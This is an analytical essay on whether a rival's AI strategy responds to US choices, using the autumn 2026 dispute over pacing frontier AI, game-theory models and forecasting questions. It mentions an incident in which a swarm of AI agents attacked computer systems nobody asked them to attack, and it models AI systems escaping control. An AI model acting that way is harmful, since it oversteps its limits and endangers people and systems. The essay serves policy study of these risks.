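# Judging whether a rival's AI strategy depends on what you do

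## The argument that the other side will proceed regardless

Many arguments for quickly building advanced artificial intelligence rest on a prediction about a rival. People who make them often grant that speed is dangerous and that more time for safety work would help, but say the other side will go ahead anyway, so slowing down would change only who gets there first. The other side is usually China when Americans argue this way, and usually another AI company when an AI company does.

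*Racing* means developing AI as fast as possible to stay or get ahead, accepting some loss of safety. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. In the second half of 2026, AI executives, the White House and Beijing argued publicly about which to choose, and the dispute centred on the prediction that the rival would proceed regardless.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

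On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signature list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 867 names and 267 anonymous signers. The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Reece (2026) quoted a passage about needing "the option to buy time", and the blogger thezvi praised the signers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for separating the groundwork for a later intervention from a call to intervene now. Fortune (2026) still presented the letter alongside a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage.

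One of the signers was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and argued that the industry must slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. He argues that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

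His plan has three steps, and model training would continue throughout. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, a step Anthropic has committed to taking on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

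The third step concerns the rival. Amodei called China the "toughest dilemma", and while arguing for a slowdown he warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Beijing rejected the essay within days.

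President Trump rejected an AI slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). His allies dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). The commentator Elliot Leavy sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

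American officials had reasoned like this for some time. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson, who reject the whole idea of a race, collected examples. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Senator Schumer, a Democrat, warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere.

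Amodei wrote in a post on 6 December 2026 that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" (quoted in International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He put the chances of such a pause at "very low", especially of one that lasted, "but we should try". This is slightly at odds with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he had written days earlier that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A pause that bound China would remove that reason but not his others, such as the benefits that a pause would delay.

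His refusal applies to a full stop, but Anthropic has taken smaller steps without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that these include a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to help build the next. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that it also delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Even people who expect China to carry on may therefore think some unilateral slowing is acceptable.

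### The argument in numbered premises

Few of the people in this quarrel set their reasoning out in full. A complete version of the argument for racing would run roughly like this:

1. The United States and China are each trying to build the most capable AI.
2. The contest can be won: whoever is ahead at some point gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. An American win would be good, or at least far better than a Chinese one.
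4. China will pursue AI in the same way whatever the United States does.
5. Losing would be worse than the accidents and shortcuts that come with speed.

Therefore the United States should develop AI as fast as it can.

Premise 4, that China will proceed whatever the United States does, does not follow from the other premises. China could be competing hard, the prize could be real, and an American win could be desirable, but China might still slow down if the United States did.

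In the forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz makes a similar separation. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead big enough for complete world domination, and distinguishes four theses: AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage, it would be good for the United States to have it, the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and trying is its best option even if rivals react badly. Advocates tend to argue about the last thesis and say little about the others.

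That fourth thesis shows that someone can favour racing without accepting premise 4. Such a person admits that an American push would provoke a Chinese one but holds that the American push is worth it anyway. This position is harder to defend, because the advocate has to weigh the Chinese reaction against the benefits of racing. Mateusz observes that advocates more often say China would race regardless. That claim is appealing because, if premise 4 is true, American racing provokes nothing and American diplomacy gains nothing, so advocates don't have to discuss either.

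Much of the disagreement concerns other premises. Arbel and Tokson mainly dispute premise 2, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors could see from the release alone that the approach was effective, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. The obvious objection is that AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. They were writing in May 2026, and their answer looks less secure now that Amodei reports drastically faster progress since about that summer, which he attributes mainly to AI helping to build AI.

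In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) also questions premise 2, though he concedes that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Those who hold premise 3 argue for it less. Anthropic opens its scenarios for the US and China in 2028 with the statement that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

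Accepting premise 4 does not settle whether to race. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei supposed that the United States was two years ahead and suggested that it could spend six months of that on making its systems safe. The *lead* is the time the party behind would need to reach the leader's present capabilities. If a fixed rival keeps working through those six months, the lead falls from 24 months to 18. Amodei saw no good options if the two sides were level. So the case for racing because China will carry on is strongest when the lead is small, and rather weak when it is large. He also pointed out that a country can stay ahead by holding its adversary back instead of speeding up, which is how he came to favour *export controls*, government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or computing access abroad.

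### Fixed and reactive rivals

In economics and game theory, a *reaction function* is a rule giving what a rival would do in response to each thing the first party might do. A *fixed rival* would keep the same AI strategy whatever the other side chose within the range under consideration, while a *reactive rival* would change its strategy in response. The table gives three possible reaction functions for China. All the numbers are invented, and 10 stands for the fastest pace the United States could manage.

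| US pace | China's pace if fixed | China's pace if it follows the US | China's pace if it exploits an opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

The last column is there because a rival that responds to what you do may not respond the way you want. A government might see an American slowdown as its chance to catch up, and then slowing down would be worse than if the rival's strategy didn't depend on yours.

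The top row is the same in all three cases, so as long as the United States runs at full speed, an observer who watches only China's pace cannot tell which case is true. Nobody disputes that China is working hard on AI, but that fact alone does little to support premise 4, which is about the lower rows.

The *response slope* is how much the rival's action changes for each unit of change in one's own. In the invented table, it is zero for the fixed China and one half for the China that follows, since a US cut of four brings a Chinese cut of two. Those who object that slowing is a "gift to China" are right that the United States loses some ground whenever the slope is below one. But if China follows, the United States gets something in return, because the most dangerous work slows in both countries. With a fixed China, it gets only whatever safety its own laboratories can add.

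A rival's speed can also change without any change in its strategy. *Dependence* here means the extent to which the rival's speed relies on the other side's models, research or chips, whatever the rival intends. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that pacing inside the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on, for example through *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China could therefore slow down because of American policy even if it ignored that policy completely.

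Amodei's post of 6 December mixes these mechanisms. He thinks a "global slowdown" is more realistic than a pause and expects it to have several causes. Export controls, crackdowns on distillation and better security at the laboratories would work through dependence, holding China back enough for democracies to pace their own development. He also expects China to slow itself "a bit" because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat, but a rival whose strategy was fixed would do the same if it had such domestic worries. Only the "negotiated restraint" he proposes, on matters such as incident hotlines and the most horrific military uses, requires China to respond to an American offer. The slowdown he hopes for is therefore compatible with China hardly reacting to what America does.

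Whether a rival will proceed regardless also depends on which of your actions are being considered. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and that even the campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for a treaty that China would also have to sign. Trump and Leavy are attacking a unilateral slowdown, which few of the people they criticise have proposed. A government might well ignore a rival's voluntary restraint and still accept a bargain it could verify, so its response to a unilateral slowdown doesn't settle whether it would join a treaty.

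### A story told in the United States, or a rival that would carry on

Some critics think premise 4 gets the order of events wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has argued that the race is partly a story told in the United States. That story is certainly common there. The White House published its AI Action Plan under the heading "Winning the Race", and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread view among US policymakers and think tanks that whoever first reaches something like human-level general AI wins outright. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get there first. Mateusz recounts that the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking a decisive advantage through such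 a system. In early 2025, Mateusz thought the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and cared mostly about particular applications, but this judgement needs checking against what China has done since.

These critics fear a *security dilemma*, in which one side's defensive step looks like a threat to the other. Suppose American officials speed up military AI because they are afraid of falling behind. Chinese planners cannot observe that fear. They see the chips, data centres and speeches, plan for the worst and speed up too. American officials then take the Chinese build-up as proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson write that each round of investment supplies "fresh evidence that the competition is real and urgent". Both sides end up less safe, and premise 4 looks better confirmed every year even though it was false at the start. In principle, restraint by one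 side could reassure the other and reverse the process, but it might not if the other side doubts the restraint is real or sees a chance to exploit it.

People can expect China to carry on without believing that it seeks world domination. Mateusz himself accepts that the Communist Party is very keen on broad AI capacity and wants to use it for economic, political and military strength. Those motives would survive an American slowdown. A government may also prefer mutual restraint and still not practise it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies in this position, agreeing that a slowdown may soon be necessary but each unable to risk slowing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, both parties would rather that both slowed than that both raced, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. A party in that position is a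 fixed rival, and goodwill will not change its course, though an enforceable agreement might. In a security dilemma, a party may be content to hold back once it is confident that the other will, which makes it reactive. Much of the disagreement over premise 4 is about which of these two situations the United States and China are in.

The same questions apply if a Chinese official makes the five-premise argument about the United States. The official could cite Trump's September remarks as good evidence for premise 4. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), Trump said he refused because restrictions would give China an edge. If that was his real reason, US strategy looks fixed from Beijing largely because Trump believes China's strategy is fixed.

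## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

People usually put premise 4 more loosely. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Next Web reported that the economist Christian Catalini had responded to the employees' letter in July by asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

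It is hard to think of an event that would prove either of them wrong. Suppose American companies slowed down and Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, then put off its next model by four months. Someone who agreed with Bessent could answer that the Chinese government hadn't paused, that Moonshot was short of chips, or that four months is too short to count. Someone who disagreed with him could find similar excuses if Moonshot sped up. Before looking at any evidence, they would have to agree on the Chinese actor, the American choice, the Chinese action, the period, and how large a change counts.

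### Five things to fix in advance

"China" is too vague an actor. The official reply to Amodei's September essay came from the commerce ministry, and the other Chinese critics Stan mentions were researchers speaking to the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. None of them sets the size of DeepSeek's next training run. According to Stan, the ministry made a similar mistake by treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Even a single company can be too broad an actor. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for their talk of doom.

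The claim needs to define our side's choice just as carefully. A slowdown could mean a full stop to training, pacing as Amodei proposes it, or an offer that takes effect only if others accept. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 interview in which the interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." His answer is some evidence about a universal pause but very little about what Google would do if Anthropic slowed down alone. Some proposals use units that anyone can count. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, for instance, suggests that the United States and China negotiate a limit on the gigawatts of new data centres.

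A rival's response could appear in its spending, training scale, release dates, safety effort or military use, and these can move in different directions. A company can hire more safety researchers while training at full speed. Release dates are an especially poor guide to speed because, as the essay *America First* points out, a company that withholds new capabilities from the public may keep improving its models in private.

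The period has to be long enough for the rival to notice. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random, exponentially distributed delay. If the average delay were six months (an invented figure), the chance that the rival had noticed after three months would be 1 − e^(−3/6), or about 39%. An analyst who checked at three months would probably see no response, even from a rival certain to respond once it knew. Budgets and construction plans take even longer to change. But five years would be too long, because so much else would have happened by then that nobody could tell what the rival was responding to.

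A useful test requires a large enough change on both sides. Astral Codex Ten argued in 2025 that AI safety measures affect the race with China so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If so, we shouldn't expect Beijing to react to them, and its failure to react wouldn't be evidence of how it would respond to a year-long halt. The change in the rival's behavior also has to exceed its normal variation. If Chinese companies' release dates often slip by two months anyway, a two-month delay after an American slowdown isn't evidence of a reaction.

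### The response slope

The simplest reaction function is a straight line:

$$y = a + bx$$

Here x is our speed and y is theirs. The constant a is how fast they would go if we stopped completely, and b is the response slope. The three invented Chinas, each of which runs at 8 when the United States runs at 10, fit such lines exactly:

| China | Reaction function | Slope b | China's speed if the US stops |
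|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | y = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Follows the US | y = 3 + 0.5x | 0.5 | 3 |
| Exploits an opening | y = 10.5 − 0.25x | −0.25 | 10.5 |

When b is near zero, the rival does much the same whatever we do. When we slow, the rival also slows if b is positive and speeds up if b is negative. For each unit of speed the United States gives up, it loses 1 − b units relative to China. If it slows by four units, it therefore loses four relative to the fixed China, two relative to the follower and five relative to the exploiter. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races contain a similar coefficient.

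China doesn't pause in any of the three rows. Even the follower keeps going at 3 after the United States has stopped. So premise 4 could be false even if Bessent is right that the Chinese won't pause, because his remark is about a and premise 4 is about b. Likewise, evidence that China has its own reasons to build AI shows that a is larger than zero but leaves b open.

A straight line also assumes that b is the same for speeding up and slowing down, which may well be wrong. According to Mateusz, critics of racing mostly fear that an American crash programme would set off a Chinese one, and he cites the Soviet nuclear arsenal that followed the Manhattan Project. That fear implies a positive slope for acceleration. But if China had already built the data centres and hired the researchers, it would have commercial reasons to keep using them after an American slowdown. It is also easier to see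 that a rival is speeding up than to prove that it is holding back. The slope might be 0.8 for speeding up and 0.1 for slowing down (invented numbers again), in which case evidence that China had matched American accelerations would be a poor reason to expect it to match a slowdown.

The slope may also depend on who is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing) while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is high enough, the firms can settle into a pattern called pacing. The firm behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms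 are level, both pause if they aren't too far beyond that point.

In this pattern, the trailing firm doesn't slow at all when the leader pauses, but it does pause once it has caught up. If China were behind and followed this strategy, its behaviour would look fixed today but turn out to be reactive once it caught up. The model is about firms that maximise profit, though its authors think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, likewise found that players' willingness to take unsafe steps depended on their opponents' moves and their own position in the race.

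The size of the step can matter as much as its direction. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm either develops at full speed or stops for good. When the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, the firm continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, it stops if and only if its rival stops. A government that reasoned this way might ignore a 10% American cut but match a complete halt, so a test with a small cut would give a slope of zero and miss the response to a halt. The same government could also go from fixed to reactive as AI became more dangerous, even if its goals stayed the same. Both firms in the model know how large the danger is, but China's actual response would depend on how dangerous its leaders believed AI to be.

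### Dependence, and offers nobody has made

If Chinese AI progress depends on American progress, it could slow when American progress slows, whatever Beijing chooses. *America First* starts from an apparent contradiction. People warn that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, but sometimes the same people say that Chinese companies advance by copying public American models.

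The response slope b describes what the rival chooses to do, so dependence needs a separate term, d:

$$y = a + (b + d)x$$

Suppose that 2 of China's 8 units of speed come from American models and shrink in proportion when the United States slows. If Beijing's strategy is fixed, then b is 0, d is 0.2 and y = 6 + 0.2x. Halving American speed from 10 to 5 would slow China from 8 to 7 without any change in Beijing's plans. An analyst who measured only speed might mistake this for restraint. An analyst can tell the difference by looking at what the rival controls directly, such as its budget and the size of its planned training runs. If those hold steady while its models improve more slowly, dependence is the more likely explanation.

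Nobody has a good figure for d. *America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models, but it calls its own argument speculative and notes that Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use. Chips may add to the dependence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*, Anthropic attributes China's closeness to the frontier partly to smuggled chips and to American computing power that Chinese companies use through foreign data centres. A slowdown that works through dependence requires no trust, but it lasts only until the rival finds a substitute.

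China's strategy might also look fixed simply because the United States has given it little to react to. In early October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. While that policy lasts, Beijing has no American offer of mutual restraint to accept or refuse.

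Amodei's essay wasn't such an offer either. He doesn't speak for the US government, and he combined his plan with a request for tighter chip restrictions. Xiang Ligang, one of the researchers in Stan's report, objected that Amodei accepts the need for eventual cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. A Chinese government willing to trade restraint for restraint could have rejected that package. American policy is a little easier for Beijing to interpret, because Trump refused to cooperate with China. Even so, turning down a general call to cooperate is different from turning down an offer of a specific Chinese limit that American inspectors could check.

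### The likelihood ratio

With the claim stated precisely, an analyst can put the same question to every piece of evidence: how often would we see this if the rival were reactive? The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the rival is fixed, divided by its probability if the rival is reactive:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{fixed})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{reactive})}$$

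The new odds that the rival is fixed are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above one favours a fixed rival and a ratio below one favours a reactive rival. If the ratio is close to one, the evidence barely changes the odds, however dramatic it looks. The table shows three cases with invented probabilities, each for an analyst who starts out 50% confident that the rival is fixed.

| Evidence | Probability if fixed | Probability if reactive | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a fixed rival |
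|---|---|---|---|---|
| China announces a huge data-centre programme while the US runs at full speed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| The US verifiably halves its pace, and a year later Chinese AI spending has not fallen by a fifth | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| The US verifiably halves its pace, and a year later Chinese AI spending has fallen by a fifth or more | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 12.5% |

A reactive rival would also build data centres if America were developing AI as fast as it could. The data-centre programme therefore doesn't show that China will never stop, though people cite this sort of news as evidence that it won't.

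*Racing to Ruin* contains an extreme version of this problem. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops, which is equivalent to a fixed rival. In the case they study, two rational firms would each rather stop if the other did, but if neither trusts the other enough, they race until disaster strikes. Until then, each behaves exactly as the crazy type would, so watching a firm continue gives a likelihood ratio of one.

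The lower half of the ratio must account for both kinds of reactive rival, followers and exploiters. Suppose Chinese spending surges after an American slowdown. An analyst might give that a 2% chance if China follows and a 60% chance if it exploits openings, and might think there is a 70% chance that a reactive China is a follower. The probability of a surge from a reactive China is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 19%. If the probability of a surge from a fixed China is 5%, the ratio is about 0.26. The surge would therefore count against the claim that China proceeds regardless, but it would also strengthen the case against slowing down.

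### Three loose claims as forecasting questions

A good forecasting question has a condition, a deadline and a way to settle it that both sides accept beforehand. The questions below restate Bessent's claim, Catalini's claim, and the common worry among AI companies that a rival will press ahead if one of them slows. The dates and thresholds are only illustrations. If the condition is never met, the question lapses.

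| Loose claim | If this happens | Will this follow? | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese won't pause | By the end of 2027 a binding US limit on the computing power of training runs takes effect, and it lasts at least six months | Within 12 months of that date, does China's central government bring in a binding limit of its own? | Yes if the State Council or a ministry publishes a rule with a numerical limit, already in force |
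| If US labs pace themselves, China won't wait | By the end of 2027 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind go six months without starting a training run larger than their previous largest, as outside evaluators confirm, while US chip rules stay the same | Between 6 and 18 months after the start of that period, does DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba release a model that took at least twice the computing power of any earlier Chinese model? | Published estimates by the research group Epoch AI |
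| If one company slows, its rival will press ahead | By 30 June 2027 Anthropic announces a delay of at least three months to a frontier training run | Within 90 days, does OpenAI announce a delay of at least one month to a run of its own? | Yes if OpenAI publishes the delay and an outside evaluator who can see its training schedule confirms it |

The question about Chinese companies measures computing power because a company decides how much to use on a model, whereas a test score would also reflect what it had learned from American models. The chip rules have to stay the same because changing them could also affect how much computing power companies use. The window opens after six months because most models released earlier would have been in training before the American slowdown began.

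A single forecast doesn't show how much China's choice depends on America's. A forecaster who gives China a 10% chance of adopting a limit if the United States adopts one also has to give the chance if the United States doesn't. If that figure is also 10%, the forecaster thinks China's choice doesn't depend on the American one, but if it is 2%, an American limit is associated with a rise of eight percentage points. Even that difference may exaggerate American influence, because Washington would be most likely to adopt a limit after a serious AI accident, and the accident might frighten Beijing into adopting one whatever Washington did. It would be better to ask for both forecasts assuming the same accident had happened.

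Events in the autumn of 2026 came close to testing the company question, though for safety effort rather than speed. After Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do likewise (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and announced it on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, the evaluation group Apollo Research, wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

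Whether OpenAI followed Anthropic depends on how the prediction is worded. A prediction that OpenAI would agree to host outside evaluators by the end of the year would have come true, but one that required employee-level access would not have so far, since Mowshowitz judges that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

The cause is uncertain as well. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling that accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The pledge is better evidence than the agreements that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, because it came on the day of Amodei's essay and before the accord. OpenAI might have signed the agreements to fulfill the accord even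 if Anthropic had done nothing.

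## What each kind of mistake costs

Suppose an analyst puts the probability that China's strategy is fixed at 70%. The United States could still make the mistake of racing when China would have slowed down, or of pacing itself when China carries on. One mistake may be much worse than the other, so the probability alone doesn't settle whether the United States should race.

### A worked example

The table gives the expected loss to the United States from each choice, using invented numbers. Zero is the loss from the best possible outcome, and 100 is the loss from a very powerful AI system that nobody can control.

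| | China is fixed | China is reactive |
|---|---|---|
| The US races | 30 | 30 |
| The US paces | 35 | 12 |

Racing costs the same in both columns because a reactive China would see the United States racing and race too.

These totals follow from one possible set of assumptions. The United States loses 100 if a system escapes control, whoever built it, and 50 if China is first with a controlled system. When both countries race, the United States has a 75% chance of being first, and whichever system comes first has a 20% chance of escaping control. The expected loss is 20 if the United States wins and 60 if China wins, for an average of 30. If the United States slows down while China keeps racing, the chance that the American system escapes control falls to 10%, but the chance that the United States is first drops to 50%, and the average loss is 35. If China slows down too, both countries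 have much more time for safety work. With a 2% chance of either system escaping control and an 80% chance that the United States is first, the expected loss is about 12.

Let p be the probability that China is fixed. The expected cost of pacing is

$$35p + 12(1 - p) = 12 + 23p$$

The loss from racing is always 30, so racing is better than pacing only when the expected loss from pacing, 12 + 23p, is more than 30. This happens when p is above 18/23, or about 0.78. The analyst at 70% should therefore pace, even though China will probably carry on regardless.

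The threshold is so high because the mistakes differ in size. Treating a reactive China as fixed lowers the outcome's value by 18, from 30 to 12, while treating a fixed China as reactive lowers it by only 5, from 35 to 30. It therefore makes sense to treat China as reactive until it is quite likely to be fixed.

"Reactive" in this table means that China follows. If a reactive China might instead speed up to exploit an opening, the cost of 12 is too low. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it follows and a 30% chance that it speeds up, and that pacing costs 45 if it speeds up. The average cost of pacing against a reactive China is then about 22, and the threshold falls to about 0.62. So the case for pacing depends on how China would react as well as on whether it would.

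### What it would be worth to know

The same numbers can be used to calculate how much it is worth to the United States to find out which China it faces. Suppose p is 0.6. Without further information, the best choice is to pace, at a cost of 25.8. If the United States could learn the answer first, it would race against a fixed China and pace against a reactive one, for an average cost of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 12 = 22.8. Learning the answer is therefore worth 3.0. If p is 0.9, the best choice without further information is to race, at a cost of 30. Learning the answer first would lower the average cost to 28.2, so it is worth 1.8.

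Information is worth the most, about 3.9, at the threshold, and nothing to someone who is already certain. It must also be able to change the decision. At p = 0.6, the odds that China is fixed are 1.5 to 1, and racing becomes the better choice only when they pass 3.6 to 1. A single piece of evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 2.4 to move the odds that far. News of a Chinese data-centre programme, with its invented ratio of 1.06, would not change the decision. A year in which China verifiably failed to respond to an American slowdown, with a ratio of 3, would make racing the better choice.

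### How a lead changes the answer

The 35 is the entry most open to dispute. If we call it c, racing is better only when p is above 18/(c − 12). The next table varies c by changing the chance that America still finishes first if it paces and China's strategy is fixed.

| Chance the US is still first | Cost of pacing against a fixed China | Race only if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 28 | never: pacing is better whatever p is |
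| 50% | 35 | 0.78 |
| 0% | 60 | 0.375 |

In the first row, pacing leads to a smaller loss than racing even if China is certain to carry on, so the choice doesn't depend on China's intentions. In the last row, pacing means certain defeat, and a 40% chance that China will carry on regardless is enough to justify racing.

Which row applies depends largely on the length of the lead. Spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, as Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk, would hardly change a country's chance of finishing first, but spending the same time would use up all of a six-month lead. Amodei could therefore call the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed "absolutely correct" and still want America to be able to slow once its lead was long enough.

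By May 2026 the American lead over China was small. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones and argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies those measures would hold back, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its motives. By its figures, the United States could slow down briefly in 2026 without losing its lead, and for considerably longer if the policy worked.

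A slowdown may also use up less of the lead than people expect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A company that spends half its computing power on research gets through this period in 18 months. Halving that share adds only about four months, for a total of 22.1, because the company's stock of chips keeps growing. The 18 months is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the result illustrates the mechanism and doesn't forecast a date.

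The table looks worse for China. Because China is behind and has no lead to give up, it would lose more by pacing against a fixed United States than the United States would lose by pacing against a fixed China. A Chinese government as worried about safety as the American one would therefore choose to race at a lower probability that its rival was fixed.

### What the formal models add

The worked example takes the rival's type as given. Formal models of AI races assume that each participant does what serves it best, and calculate what that is. They show what would make a rival carry on or hold back, but the value of p for the real China has to come from evidence about China.

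*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

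Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It will stay behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the safest the leader can be without losing is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

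With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 (invented values), the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead cuts that chance to 20%. If the leader instead keeps the lead of 0.2 and raises its safety to 0.6, the other team overtakes it with safety just under 0.4, so the chance of disaster is still 60% and the leader has lost. The rival exploits this opening out of self-interest, and lower enmity would remove much of its reason to do so.

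More information can be harmful in this model. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities that range from 0 to 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% when both capabilities are known to both teams. The calculation of the value of certainty assumed that one side learns how its rival would react. If both sides also learned that they were nearly equal in capability, some of that benefit could disappear.

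*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time and learning. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a dangerous technology, which they understand better over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. Both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

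The trailing state is cautious if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners. If enmity is high and cutting corners would give it a real chance, it takes the risk. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster. In that case the danger falls if the trailing state catches up, because it can then compete with technology it understands better. So although a big enough lead makes the rival give up, a moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival may be more dangerous than a tie.

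*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models which behaviour spreads when teams imitate whoever does well. Each team develops AI safely or unsafely. Unsafe teams are faster by a factor s but have a probability r of a disaster in which they lose everything. Some teams always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move.

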